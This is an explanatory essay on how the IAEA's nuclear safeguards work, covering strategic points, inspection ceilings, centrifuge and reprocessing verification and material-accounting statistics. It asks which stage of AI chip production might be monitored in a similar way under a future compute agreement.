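# Nuclear safeguards' strategic points as a model for monitoring the AI chip supply chain

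## Strategic points and the making of an AI chip

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, uses nuclear safeguards to verify that states do not divert declared nuclear material to weapons and that they hold no undeclared material. Its inspectors take measurements at agreed places inside each plant, called strategic points, and concentrate on the stages of the nuclear industry that produce material close to what a bomb needs.

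Some writers on AI governance would like to apply the approach used in nuclear safeguards to AI chips. Developers train and run large AI models on these specialised chips, so an international agreement on computing power would need a way to know how many exist and where they are. No such agreement is in force, and international inspection of chip factories is so far only a proposal, without the half-century of practice behind nuclear safeguards. Whether the approach could carry over depends on whether chip production has a stage that resembles uranium enrichment or plutonium separation.

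### How uranium becomes weapons material

A mill concentrates uranium ore into a crude oxide called yellowcake, and a conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas for enrichment. Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant raises that share to a few percent for most power reactors, or much higher for a weapon. A fabrication plant then makes the uranium into fuel, and a reactor burns the fuel and turns part of the remaining uranium into plutonium. The operator then either stores the spent fuel or sends it to a reprocessing plant, which separates the plutonium and leftover uranium from the radioactive waste.

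A state that wants a bomb has two main routes to the material. It can enrich uranium well past reactor grade, or irradiate uranium and extract the plutonium. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls the products of both routes "direct use material", meaning material that a state could make into an explosive device without further enrichment or transmutation. This category includes highly enriched uranium (20% or more uranium-235) and nearly all plutonium. Natural uranium and low-enriched uranium (below 20%) are "indirect use material", because a state would have to enrich or irradiate them first.

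### The 1972 rule

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. It obliges every member without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in its peaceful activities. The IAEA negotiates an agreement with each of these states based on a template, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Specialists know it by its document number, INFCIRC/153.

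Paragraph 28 gives the objective as the timely detection of any diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material from peaceful use, and deterrence through the risk of early detection. This aim is modest, since inspectors are expected to detect a diversion soon enough for other governments to react, not to stop it.

The main tool is bookkeeping, supplemented by seals and cameras, the "important complementary measures" of paragraph 29. The plant's operator keeps records, the state runs a national accounting system based on them, and the IAEA checks the state's findings with its own measurements. To do this, the agency divides the industry into material balance areas, which are areas inside or outside a plant where it is possible to determine how much material enters, leaves and is present. Material is measured at key measurement points, which are locations where it is in a measurable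 form, typically the inputs, outputs and stores.

Suppose a material balance area starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 290 kg. Its book inventory is then 510 kg. If the operator stops work, measures everything and finds 507 kg, the material unaccounted for is 3 kg. The difference could be due to theft, residue in the pipes or ordinary measurement error, so paragraph 30 requires the IAEA to give the limits of accuracy along with the figure.

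Paragraph 33 excludes mining and ore processing from safeguards. Under paragraph 34, the full procedures start when material reaches a composition and purity suitable for making fuel or for enrichment. Before that point, a state only has to report certain imports and exports, although the Additional Protocol, a later agreement that widens the IAEA's information and access, also requires states to supply some information about their mines. After that point, safeguards apply to all the material in every peaceful activity until the IAEA determines that the material has left the country, has gone into an agreed non-nuclear use, or is consumed or beyond practical recovery.

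Paragraph 6 commits the IAEA to safeguarding the flow of material "by use of instruments and other techniques at certain strategic points", so far as technology permits. Paragraph 116 defines a strategic point as a location that the agency selects while examining a plant's design. Under normal conditions, the information from all strategic points together must be necessary and sufficient for safeguards. Some strategic points are key measurement points, while at others the agency only keeps a camera or a seal.

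The choice of strategic points also legally determines where inspectors may go. At first they have access to any location where the state's initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that there is nuclear material. Once the state and the IAEA have written the strategic points into a detailed annex, the Subsidiary Arrangements, paragraph 76 limits routine inspections to those points and to the records. The IAEA can seek wider access through a special inspection, but must consult the state first.

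### Two ideas that people run together

In INFCIRC/153, a "strategic point" is a place within a plant, such as a tank where an operator samples a solution or the door of a storage room. People outside the field often mistake the term for a chokepoint, a stage of an industry that everybody depends on and that is therefore worth watching. Plants of little interest to a bomb-maker also have strategic points.

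Sub-paragraph 6(c) contains a separate idea that is closer to a chokepoint. In it, the IAEA undertakes to concentrate verification on the stages that involve material "from which nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices could readily be made", and to minimise it for other material, on condition that this does not hamper safeguards. The less sensitive stages still receive some verification.

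How much more? Paragraph 80 contains ceilings on routine inspection, in man-days (one inspector at a plant for up to eight hours). For a reactor or a sealed store the ceiling is a sixth of a man-year, or 50 man-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, or uranium enriched to more than 5%, it is

$$30\sqrt{E}$$

man-days, where $E$ is the plant's inventory or annual throughput, whichever is greater, and the ceiling never falls below 450 man-days. With 900 units of material the formula gives 900 man-days. All other plants get 100 man-days plus a small allowance that grows with the amount of material. Notice periods follow the same division: the IAEA must announce most routine inspections a week ahead, but 24 hours is enough at the plants with the higher ceiling.

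$E$ is measured in "effective kilograms", which weight material by how close it is to weapons use. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, so a tonne counts as 1,000. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, the formula multiplies the weight in kilograms by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of 4% reactor fuel counts as 1,000 × 0.04², or 1.6 effective kilograms. A tonne of natural uranium counts as 0.1.

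Neither sub-paragraph 6(c) nor paragraph 80 names enrichment plants, so they are classified by the material present. An enrichment plant that makes ordinary reactor fuel at 4% falls among the "other" plants for the purpose of the ceilings, even though the same machines could in principle go on to produce weapons material. Under the 1972 text, a plant's classification therefore depends mostly on what it holds and much less on what it could make. Anyone drafting a similar rule for chip factories will have to choose between those two measures or combine them. The ceilings are only upper limits, and a state that thinks the agency is concentrating unduly on particular plants can ask for consultations under paragraph 82.

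Both ideas might be applied to chips. The first concerns where to put the counters, cameras and seals in a given factory, and the second concerns which kind of factory should get most of the inspectors. A plan that watched one stage of chip production and ignored everything after it would use only half the nuclear model, because the IAEA's focus on sensitive stages depends on lighter accounting for everything else.

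### How much material, and how fast

The model agreement left "significant quantities" and "timely" undefined. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) recounts that a standing advisory group of technical experts worked on the problem for several years and proposed figures in 1977. The group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the IAEA accepted them as such.

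A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material that could be enough to make one explosive device, allowing for losses during production. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into finished metal parts for a weapon, pessimistically assuming that it already has the workshops, has rehearsed the process and has built the rest of the bomb. Detection goals are roughly based on conversion times. The first two columns of figures below are in the current *Glossary*. The detection goals are from the edition in force when Cochran wrote, and applied to states that the IAEA had not concluded were free of undeclared material. The 2022 edition treats detection time as a planning estimate and gives no fixed figures in its definition.

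| Material | Significant quantity (IAEA) | Conversion time (IAEA) | Detection goal (Cochran) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium, unirradiated | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
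| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The uranium figures count only the uranium-235. At 4% enrichment, 75 kg of it means nearly 1.9 tonnes of uranium.

Cochran, drawing on earlier work by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium are about eight times too large. The group estimates that a skilled state could get a one-kiloton explosion from about 1 kg of plutonium, and that even a state with low technical capability would need only 3 kg. Cochran found the conversion time for metal reasonable, since by his reconstruction Los Alamos made the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. But a one-month detection goal then makes little sense, because the parts could be ready weeks before detection was due. In his view, this also leaves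 far too little time for diplomacy to work after an alarm. He reported that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than even these goals implied.

The thresholds are working compromises that physics alone does not determine, which gives less reason to expect that equivalent thresholds for chips could be derived from first principles. Negotiators would have to decide how many missing chips matter and how quickly their loss must be detected, and whatever they chose would be open to the same two complaints.

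### Where the rule came from

The idea that some nuclear activities are more dangerous than others is older than the IAEA. Roehrlich (2018), in *Negotiating Verification*, traces it to American plans of 1946, which would have transferred the "dangerous" activities from national control to an international authority. When the Soviet Union proposed periodic inspection of nationally owned plants in 1947, Western governments objected that inspection alone would not find clandestine weapons programmes. The world later adopted roughly the system the Soviet Union had proposed. Roehrlich also shows that states worried throughout that inspectors might carry out industrial espionage.

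The NPT increased the worry. Earlier IAEA safeguards had covered particular installations, or particular batches of material that one country supplied to another. The treaty would extend them to a country's whole nuclear industry, but only in states without nuclear weapons. West German and Japanese firms could expect foreign inspectors in their plants, while their American competitors did not have to admit any.

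Engineers at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, West Germany, worked on a technical answer. In *Safeguards System Studies and Fuel Cycle Analysis*, Häfele, Gmelin and colleagues (1968) argued that inspecting isolated facilities had suited an age of research reactors, but that commercial nuclear power made it more important to follow the flow of material from plant to plant, using instruments at certain strategic points. The centre's engineers tried the method on paper for a reprocessing plant and identified three strategic points. The method would appeal to industry because inspectors would not need access to the rest of a plant if a few measurements could account for the material.

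The preamble of the NPT endorses the same principle in nearly the same words, though a preamble creates no duty. The treaty had already been open for signature for some months when the Karlsruhe paper appeared, so the paper is good evidence of the reasoning behind the principle but weaker evidence of who got it into the treaty.

A committee set up by the IAEA's governing board in April 1970 turned the principle into procedure over 82 meetings. Ungerer (1971), the West German delegate, described the bargaining in *Safeguards*. Several states with large nuclear industries had signed the NPT but would not ratify it until they had seen acceptable inspection terms. Others, including some that had stayed out of the treaty, mainly wanted to avoid paying for safeguards. The industrial states got routine access restricted to jointly defined strategic points, ceilings on inspection, a requirement to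 hand over only the minimum information, a duty of confidentiality and a say over which inspectors came. INFCIRC/153 also lets a state request a special material balance area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that the agency can account for what goes in and what comes out without studying the step. Developing countries got their contributions held at about the 1971 level, and countries that only mined uranium were not subject to safeguards because these started at a later stage.

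Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, whose account appeared alongside Ungerer's, stated the industrial view most plainly. He wanted to divide the fuel cycle into blocks and leave normal work and proprietary information inside each block undisturbed. He thought inspectors' occasional observations might not be the most reliable evidence. He also admitted that delegates had sometimes left with different understandings of what they had agreed to, partly for lack of time.

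Strategic points were a concession as well as a detection technique, and probably the concession that made the agreement possible. Inspectors got regular access to the places that mattered for accounting and gave up a general right to look around. The drawback of that arrangement became clear later, in Iraq. Chip makers guard their processes at least as closely as nuclear firms did in 1970, and they will probably press for a similar bargain. Peter Kelly, a British delegate writing in the same collection, was already wondering whether the pattern could be copied, with suitable changes, in other areas of disarmament.

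### From design to server

An AI chip here means a data-centre accelerator, which developers use to train or run AI models. It combines one or more pieces of computing silicon with fast memory in a single package. Its production goes roughly as follows.

1. Design: engineers at a company such as Nvidia lay out billions of transistors in software and send the finished layout to a manufacturer, which has it turned into a set of patterned plates called masks.
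2. Lithography: machines from specialist suppliers, above all ASML of the Netherlands, use light to print the mask patterns onto a disc of silicon called a wafer.
3. Wafer fabrication: a factory, or "fab", such as those of TSMC in Taiwan, alternates printing with etching, coating and chemical treatment over hundreds of steps until the wafer carries a grid of logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing.
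4. Memory: separate factories make memory dies and stack them into high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic die quickly enough to keep it busy.
5. Advanced packaging: a plant cuts the logic dies from the wafer and joins them to HBM stacks, with dense wiring between them, to form one working unit.
6. Testing: machines run each finished package, reject the failures and sort the rest by performance.
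7. Server assembly: manufacturers mount the chips on boards, add power, cooling and networking, and build them into the servers that go to data centres.

The list simplifies the production process. Lithography machines operate inside the fab, so steps 2 and 3 happen in the same building. Lithography is a separate stage for monitoring purposes because a small industry builds the machines. Testing happens at several stages, starting while the dies are still on the wafer. Manufacturers produce memory and logic chips in parallel and combine them only at packaging.

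Still, the nuclear vocabulary fits in places. Raw silicon, blank wafers and process chemicals are comparable to ore. They go into every kind of electronics, and the reasoning that left mines outside safeguards would exclude them too. A packaging plant could be a material balance area, with key measurement points where logic dies arrive, where HBM stacks are stored and where tested units leave. If 10,000 good dies enter over some period and each unit uses one die, the finished units, rejects and remaining stock should add up to 10,000.

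### Six questions for judging a stage

The vocabulary does not settle which stage, if any, deserves the treatment that enrichment and reprocessing get. The nuclear rule suggests six questions to ask about each candidate. They were devised for this comparison, and no treaty or agency uses them. A stage can be worth monitoring without doing well on all six.

1. Must every AI chip pass through it? In the nuclear case no single stage would qualify, because a state can take the uranium route or the plutonium route. Enrichment and reprocessing have to be watched as a pair. A chip stage with a practical bypass would likewise need a partner.

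2. How few sites are there? Paragraph 6 calls for the best possible cost-effectiveness, and the ceilings in paragraph 80 apply plant by plant, so the effort grows with the number of plants. Ten plants at the 450-day minimum ceiling would already permit 4,500 man-days of inspection a year, or 15 full-time inspectors on the IAEA's own reckoning of 300 days each.

3. Can the output be counted? Nuclear accountants distinguish bulk material, such as liquids and powders, from items, such as fuel assemblies that each have an identity. Bulk material always leaves some measurement error for a cheat to hide in. Chips are separate objects for most of their production, which is a real advantage over plutonium solution, though a count of wafers does not reveal how many working dies came off them.

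4. How close is it to a usable chip? Conversion time is the nuclear yardstick, and it runs from about a week for plutonium metal to as much as a year for low-enriched uranium. For chips the equivalent is the time and further equipment that someone would need to get from the stage's output to a working accelerator.

5. How hard is it to copy in secret? The IAEA picks strategic points from design information that the state supplies, so they are no help against a plant that the state has never mentioned. If a government could easily build a second, hidden version of a stage, concentrating inspectors on the declared one would achieve little.

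6. Can controlled products be told from exempt ones? INFCIRC/153 lets a state exempt small amounts, up to a kilogram of the most sensitive material or ten tonnes of natural uranium, and it makes room for non-nuclear uses such as alloys and ceramics. With uranium an instrument can settle the matter, because enrichment is a physical property with an agreed line at 20%. Fabs make processors for phones and games on much the same equipment as AI chips, and nothing like an isotope ratio separates them. An agreement would need a dividing line in some other property, perhaps computing speed or memory bandwidth, that an inspector could check on the chip itself.

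## Enrichment and reprocessing plants

Inspectors at an enrichment plant mostly check steel cylinders of uranium, and the plant's owners do not want outsiders to see their machines. At a reprocessing plant, inspectors mostly check tanks of plutonium dissolved in acid, and even the owner cannot measure exactly how much plutonium is in the pipes. A chip factory would share the secrecy problem and might have a milder form of the measurement problem.

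### Why reactor fuel is most of the way to a bomb

Most modern enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride gas very fast so that the heavier uranium-238 drifts outwards. Each centrifuge enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers pipe many together into a cascade, in which each stage passes richer gas to the next.

They measure the effort in separative work units (SWU), which are proportional to the total running time of the machines:

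$$\text{SWU} = P\,V(x_P) + W\,V(x_W) - F\,V(x_F), \qquad V(x) = (2x-1)\ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

Here $F$, $P$ and $W$ are the kilograms of uranium in the feed, the product and the depleted waste (called tails), and each $x$ is the fraction of uranium-235 in the corresponding stream.

Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, lecture slides from Los Alamos National Laboratory, calculated that producing one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment) takes about 5,360 separative work units (SWU), starting from natural uranium and leaving 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. The weights in the table are derived from his uranium-235 figures.

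| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work left to reach 90% | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none |
| Power-reactor fuel, 3.5% | 780 kg | 1,980 SWU | 63% |
| Research-reactor fuel, 19.75% | 130 kg | 520 SWU | 91% |
| Possible naval fuel, 54% | 46 kg | 160 SWU | 97% |

Enrichment removes uranium-238, most of it early in the process. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.5% enrichment there are 28, and at 20% there are four.

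Boyer also modelled a plant of roughly the size that Iran had at Natanz, with 54 cascades of 164 centrifuges. If its operator fed a stockpile of uranium enriched to 3.5% back through the centrifuges, reaching about 19% would take 104 days. Going from there to 61% would take another 11 days, and from 61% to 91% only two more. Inspectors who waited for weapons-grade uranium to appear would therefore have very little time left.

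### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

The obvious place to look for such misuse is the cascade hall, where the centrifuges stand. For years, inspectors could not go in, because the owners worried about commercial secrets and everyone worried that a leaked centrifuge design would help another country build a bomb. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of interviews from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, a former IAEA official recalls that his inspectors asked to enter the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands and were refused. They could work outside the hall, but he thought this gave no assurance against diversion or higher enrichment.

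The governments of Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia took up the problem together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate. The first three were partners in the enrichment company Urenco. Menzel (1984), in *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants*, dates the start of this Hexapartite Safeguards Project to November 1980 and reports that the participants studied the question for two and a half years. They settled on "limited-frequency unannounced access", which lets inspectors enter the cascade hall a few times a year, at short notice, to carry out an agreed list of activities.

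The main alternative was to keep inspectors out of the hall and surround it with instruments to detect anything going in or out. An IAEA booklet on inspection practice (IAEA, 1985) described this option as complex, costly and intrusive. Because it would have required much heavier surveillance around the hall, allowing inspectors limited access was probably cheaper for the owners too.

The negotiations were difficult even among friendly governments. Walker (2017), in *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project*, found from documents released by the American, British and German governments that disputes, particularly over access, had already delayed a standard approach for more than a decade. The three Urenco governments struggled to agree on a common position during the project's first year, and by late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the IAEA over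 Almelo. Walker still thinks the result was worth the trouble, partly because joint ownership of the technology was itself a barrier to proliferation.

The participants agreed on what inspectors would do in the cascade hall, but they never resolved a more basic disagreement over whether NPT safeguards should address undeclared material and activities. The United States thought they should, and West Germany and Japan did not. According to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades*, the project also concluded, in February 1983, that the approach should apply equally to all holders of the technology. This addressed a complaint similar to the one West German and Japanese firms had made about the NPT itself.

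Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009), in *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, describe how the compromise works in practice. Inspectors normally get into the hall within two hours of asking. They look at the pipework and do not need to see the rotors and bearings, which are the main secrets and sit inside closed casings. Reference photographs of the hall stay at the plant in an enclosure locked under both IAEA and national seals, so neither side can open it alone. Operators generally do not allow video cameras in the hall. Some countries also refuse visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, which seems a weakness in a system that relies on surprise.

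Relations have since become friendlier. Urenco has announced a centre at its British site where IAEA inspectors will train and engineers will develop safeguards equipment.

### Weighing, visiting and swiping

Boyer lists three ways to misuse a declared centrifuge plant. The operator could enrich uranium beyond the declared level, remove some of the declared uranium, or bring in undeclared uranium to make extra, unrecorded reactor-grade product. No single inspection method detects all three.

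The checks on cylinders mainly guard against the removal of uranium. A centrifuge cascade holds very little gas at any moment, and nearly all the plant's uranium sits outside it in steel cylinders. Feed and tails cylinders hold about 14 tonnes each, and a typical product cylinder holds 2.5 tonnes. Boyer estimates that a secret plant with 2,900 centrifuges could turn about 1.9 tonnes of reactor-grade hexafluoride, less than one product cylinder holds, into a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium in 140 days.

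Inspectors choose cylinders at random, weigh them and measure the enrichment of the contents. For a quick measurement, they hold a gamma-ray detector against the cylinder. The steel absorbs some of the radiation, so they first measure its thickness with an ultrasonic gauge. Boyer puts the uncertainty of this method at 5% to 25%. It will detect a cylinder that contains the wrong material or has lost much of its uranium-235. To catch an operator who removes a little from every cylinder, inspectors need to send samples to a laboratory, which can measure enrichment to within 0.1% to 0.5%.

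Sources disagree about how accurately inspectors can weigh a cylinder. Boyer puts the error at about 1 to 5 kg, while Durst and colleagues put the error of the IAEA's portable scale at 1% to 5% of the total weight, which is at least 140 kg for a 14-tonne cylinder. If the larger figure is right, inspectors can use the portable scale to detect an empty cylinder but not one missing a small share of its contents. For that they would have to rely on the operator's own scales, which are accurate to about 0.01%, and make sure that nobody had tampered with them.

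After checking a cylinder, the inspector can seal it. The cylinder then counts as a single item, and if the seal is intact at the next visit, nobody has to measure the cylinder again. This preserves what inspectors call continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what a plant produced and where it went. If a forklift knocks the seal off, that continuity is lost and someone has to repeat the measurement. The IAEA also keeps a running total of all the discrepancies at the plant. When that total approaches 75 kg of uranium-235, the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium, the agency may ask for more measurements, and if the problem persists, it can refer the matter to its governing board.

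Unannounced access is meant to detect enrichment beyond the declared level. To make weapons-grade uranium in a plant designed for reactor fuel, the operator has to connect more stages in series or feed the product back through the machines in batches. Connecting more stages means moving pipes, and batch recycling needs different or modified feed and take-off points. Inspectors compare the pipework with the reference photographs, hold radiation detectors against the pipes that carry the gas and seal valves that should stay open or shut. The method presumably works because an operator can't restore a rearranged cascade in two hours. The IAEA bases the number of visits on how long an operator would need to rearrange the cascade and then produce one significant quantity. Its 1985 estimate was 4 to 12 visits a year, and Durst and colleagues report 4 to 14.

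Inspectors also use swipe sampling to look for over-enrichment, including any that took place between visits. They wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory checks the particles on it for highly enriched uranium. The 1985 booklet did not list swipes among the activities in the cascade hall, but by 2009 they were an established part of these visits. Swipes partly make up for the lack of gas samples from the hall, which inspectors are in principle entitled to but seldom get. A positive swipe still needs interpretation, and Boyer warns inspectors to avoid contaminating their samples and to learn the site's history, because old work can also leave traces.

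Extra production from undeclared feed is the hardest misuse to catch. The enrichment level matches the declaration, so detectors and swipe samples show nothing unusual. The accounts still balance because neither the feed nor the product is recorded. Inspectors can look for unexplained feed equipment in the hall or for output higher than the records allow. They can also inspect several plants at the same time, in case one has borrowed cylinders from another to cover a gap. Boyer wanted to detect this misuse with instruments then in development, such as load cells that continuously weigh the cylinders connected to the plant and monitors that measure the enrichment of gas in the pipes. He also quoted the operators' reply that nobody would ever divert undeclared product. Inspectors would face the same problem at a chip factory that ran wafers through its machines without recording them.

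### Material unaccounted for

Spent fuel assemblies arrive at a reprocessing plant in shielded casks and go into a pool, where inspectors can count them, identify each one, and watch them by camera. A machine then chops up the fuel rods, and the pieces dissolve in nitric acid. After that, inspectors have no separate items to count until the plutonium goes into a product container.

Nobody knows exactly how much plutonium the fuel contains until it dissolves, because the figures from the reactor are only calculations. According to the IAEA, the tank that receives the dissolved fuel is the first and only place where the amount can be determined. The operator measures the volume of liquid there, takes a sample to find the plutonium concentration, and multiplies the two. The operator measures the plutonium leaving the process the same way in a second tank. The chemical equipment and pipes between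 the two tanks are behind concrete walls, and the IAEA admitted that it is nearly impossible to be sure that no pipe bypasses the measurement points.

The IAEA's inspectors therefore check the pipework against the design, seal valves and watch the operator calibrate the tanks. They send their own samples to an independent laboratory. They also compare the ratio of plutonium to uranium at the two ends of the process, because a change could mean that some plutonium has gone elsewhere. While the plant is running, they need to be present or on call around the clock. For a plant that handled 200 tonnes of spent fuel a year, the agency estimated that inspection would take about 850 man-days.

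The same booklet allowed about 116 man-days of inspection for a centrifuge plant with a capacity of up to a million SWU a year. By Boyer's figures, a plant at the top of that range could make about 187 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a year if it made nothing else. The reprocessing plant, at two tonnes of plutonium a year, would separate 250 significant quantities. It gets about seven times as much inspection as the centrifuge plant, despite their similar potential. This is partly because liquids are harder to verify and partly because the 1972 rule weights inspection by the material a plant holds.

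Written out as a formula, the material unaccounted for in each accounting period is

$$\text{MUF} = \text{opening inventory} + \text{receipts} - \text{shipments} - \text{closing inventory}$$

Take a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, and suppose that the overall measurement uncertainty is 1% of this throughput. The standard error of the annual balance is

$$0.01 \times 8{,}000\ \text{kg} = 80\ \text{kg},$$

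or ten significant quantities of 8 kg each. Even if nobody took anything, the plant would report a discrepancy of more than 80 kg in about one year out of three.

The IAEA plans for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5%. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution, a 5% false-alarm rate means raising the alarm only when more than about 132 kg appears to be missing. A thief would then have to take about 263 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the chance of detection reached 95%. A theft of 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nothing was taken. To detect 8 kg reliably from the annual balance, the plant would need a standard error of about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of its throughput.

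This example assumes that every batch has the same error, as it would if a tank were miscalibrated. Independent errors partly cancel out. If the plant measured 100 batches of 80 kg, each with its own random 1% error, the standard error for the year would be only 8 kg. Real plants have both kinds of error, and better instruments and more samples mostly reduce the random kind.

### When the books do not balance

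Discrepancies often have ordinary explanations. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe in West Germany that separated around 300 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA discovered that the operator was filtering samples before analysing them, which removed small particles of undissolved fuel, so nobody measured the plutonium in them. In the process itself, such particles went into the waste, and inspectors thought they explained part of the plant's discrepancy. The quantities were very small, but Ehinger and Johnson say they remain virtually impossible to determine.

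The shortfall at Tokai in Japan was larger. In January 2003 the Japanese government reported that it had reached 206 kg of plutonium over about 25 years, roughly 3% of all the plutonium the plant had handled. After further study the government cut the figure to 59 kg and attributed most of the rest to waste and radioactive decay. The 59 kg was still more than seven significant quantities.

At THORP, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England, the material really had gone missing from the process. A broken pipe leaked dissolved fuel into a sealed concrete cell for months, until a camera inspection found the pool in April 2005. The pool held about 83 cubic metres of liquid containing some 160 kg of plutonium, or twenty significant quantities. None of it left the building, and the operator later recovered it. A mismatch in the accounts had prompted the search, but far too late for a system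 that aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium within a month.

### Catching a fast theft and a slow one

One remedy is to calculate the material balance more often. In near-real-time accounting, the operator estimates what is in the tanks and columns while the plant is running, instead of waiting for a shutdown and clean-out. Less plutonium passes through in a week than in a year, so the error on each balance is smaller. An American-led programme of experiments at Tokai, which PNNL summarises, recommended this technique along with continuous monitoring of liquid in the tanks, more accurate volume measurements, and cameras and seals.

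Hakkila, Gutmacher and colleagues (1981), in *Integrated International Safeguards Concepts for Fuel Reprocessing*, calculated how likely inspectors using such measures would be to notice the loss of 8 kg of plutonium over different periods. They based their calculations on the design of a large American plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. For the accounting figures, they assumed a 5% false-alarm rate and inspectors with instruments as good as the operator's. Surveillance here means sensors on the openings in the walls around an area.

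| Area and method | About a week | 30 days | 180 days | 360 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chopping and dissolving, accounting | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Fuel receipt to dissolving, surveillance | over 0.95 | over 0.95 | over 0.95 | over 0.95 |
| Chemical separation, accounting | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Plutonium store, accounting | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Plutonium store, surveillance | over 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

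Accounting does well in the chemical process if the thief is in a hurry, and surveillance covers the front end of the plant, where accounting is weak. In the plutonium store both methods fail against a patient thief. If the two worked independently and nobody falsified the data, the chance that at least one of them would notice a loss spread over 360 days would be

$$1 - (1-0.13)(1-0.19) \approx 0.30.$$

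Over 30 days, the same sum gives about 0.86. Hakkila and colleagues warned that they knew no proper way to combine the methods into one score, so these totals are only illustrations. Their surveillance figures also depended on sensors that engineers still had to develop. They concluded that slow diversion from the process and the store remained an unsolved problem because of the plant's high throughput and unavoidable measurement errors.

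One recommendation was to change the plant itself by storing less plutonium. The store in the table holds 9.9 tonnes, and every measurement error applies to the whole stock. If it held one tonne, the chance of detecting a one-week theft through accounting would rise from 0.26 to 0.99.

Seals and process records also help inspectors. Once inspectors have measured and sealed a container, they do not have to measure it again, and the error that accumulates in the rest of the inventory no longer affects it. At Karlsruhe, inspectors copied readings by hand from the paper charts of 25 tanks. The operator controlled the charts, but a false entry for one tank would have needed matching false entries for the tanks before and after it. Ehinger and Johnson thought the old paper system was easier to follow than later digital ones, because an inspector could see at a glance what the plant was doing.

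### Rokkasho

Japan's Rokkasho plant combined these methods. According to Sekiguchi (2014), construction began in 1993, active testing began in March 2006, and the plant has a capacity of 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. He estimates that this would yield four tonnes of plutonium, while the Rising Powers Initiative, an academic project, puts the yield at about eight tonnes in a summary. The higher figure fits better with other plants. Karlsruhe recovered about 300 kg of plutonium from 30 tonnes of fuel, or 1%, and the same share at Rokkasho would be eight tonnes, the quantity in the worked example above.

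At older plants, the IAEA learned the details only about six months before operation, when the building was finished, so it had to retrofit its equipment. At Rokkasho, engineers included inspection in the design. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency (JAEA) describes near-real-time accounting in the main process, along with equipment monitoring and protection against sample tampering. Instruments measure each plutonium container as it enters the store, and two separate containment and surveillance systems then monitor it, so inspectors have less to remeasure at the annual inventory.

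Japan and the IAEA share most of the equipment. The instruments send data to a common database, and each side takes its own copy and draws its own conclusions. According to Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), the two have also jointly run a laboratory at the plant since 2005. Sharing saves money and reduces interference with the plant, but each side must be able to trust results from equipment it does not fully control. JAEA stresses how much work went into procedures that would let both sides obtain independent data from one laboratory.

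Ehinger and Johnson judged it the IAEA's largest safeguards task up to that time. The operator and the Japanese government had to work out the approach over many years with an agency whose staff kept changing. For eight tonnes of plutonium a year, the 1972 ceiling formula permits $30\sqrt{8{,}000}$, or about 2,700 man-days of inspection, which is nine inspectors working full time at a single plant. Automation can reduce that work. JAEA reports that inspectors at a Japanese plutonium fuel factory could cut the number of items they checked to about a third in any month when near-real-time accounting gave a good result.

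Whether these measures are enough remains in dispute. Greenpeace's *New Japanese plutonium plant to increase proliferation risk*, a 2002 campaign document, reviewed the planned methods and agreed with the US Office of Technology Assessment that the IAEA had not shown it could safeguard large plants. Rokkasho's designers did much to speed up detection and make cheating more complicated, but they could not eliminate the 1% problem. A slow diversion hidden in measurement error is still the hardest case.

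### Secrecy and counting in a chip factory

The centrifuge agreement suggests that trade secrets don't have to rule out inspection. Inspectors agreed not to look inside the machines but got access to the pipework, which was enough to check whether a plant was making what its owner had declared. A chip agreement could, for example, let inspectors see the material entering and leaving a production area, with reference records kept in the factory under joint seal.

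There are two reasons for caution. First, inspectors can tell from an enrichment plant's pipework whether it has switched from reactor fuel to weapons material, but a chip factory may have no equally visible sign that it has switched from phone processors to AI chips. Second, the Hexapartite participants were mostly allies and still took two and a half years to agree, after a decade of deadlock, while an agreement on computing power would probably have to include rivals.

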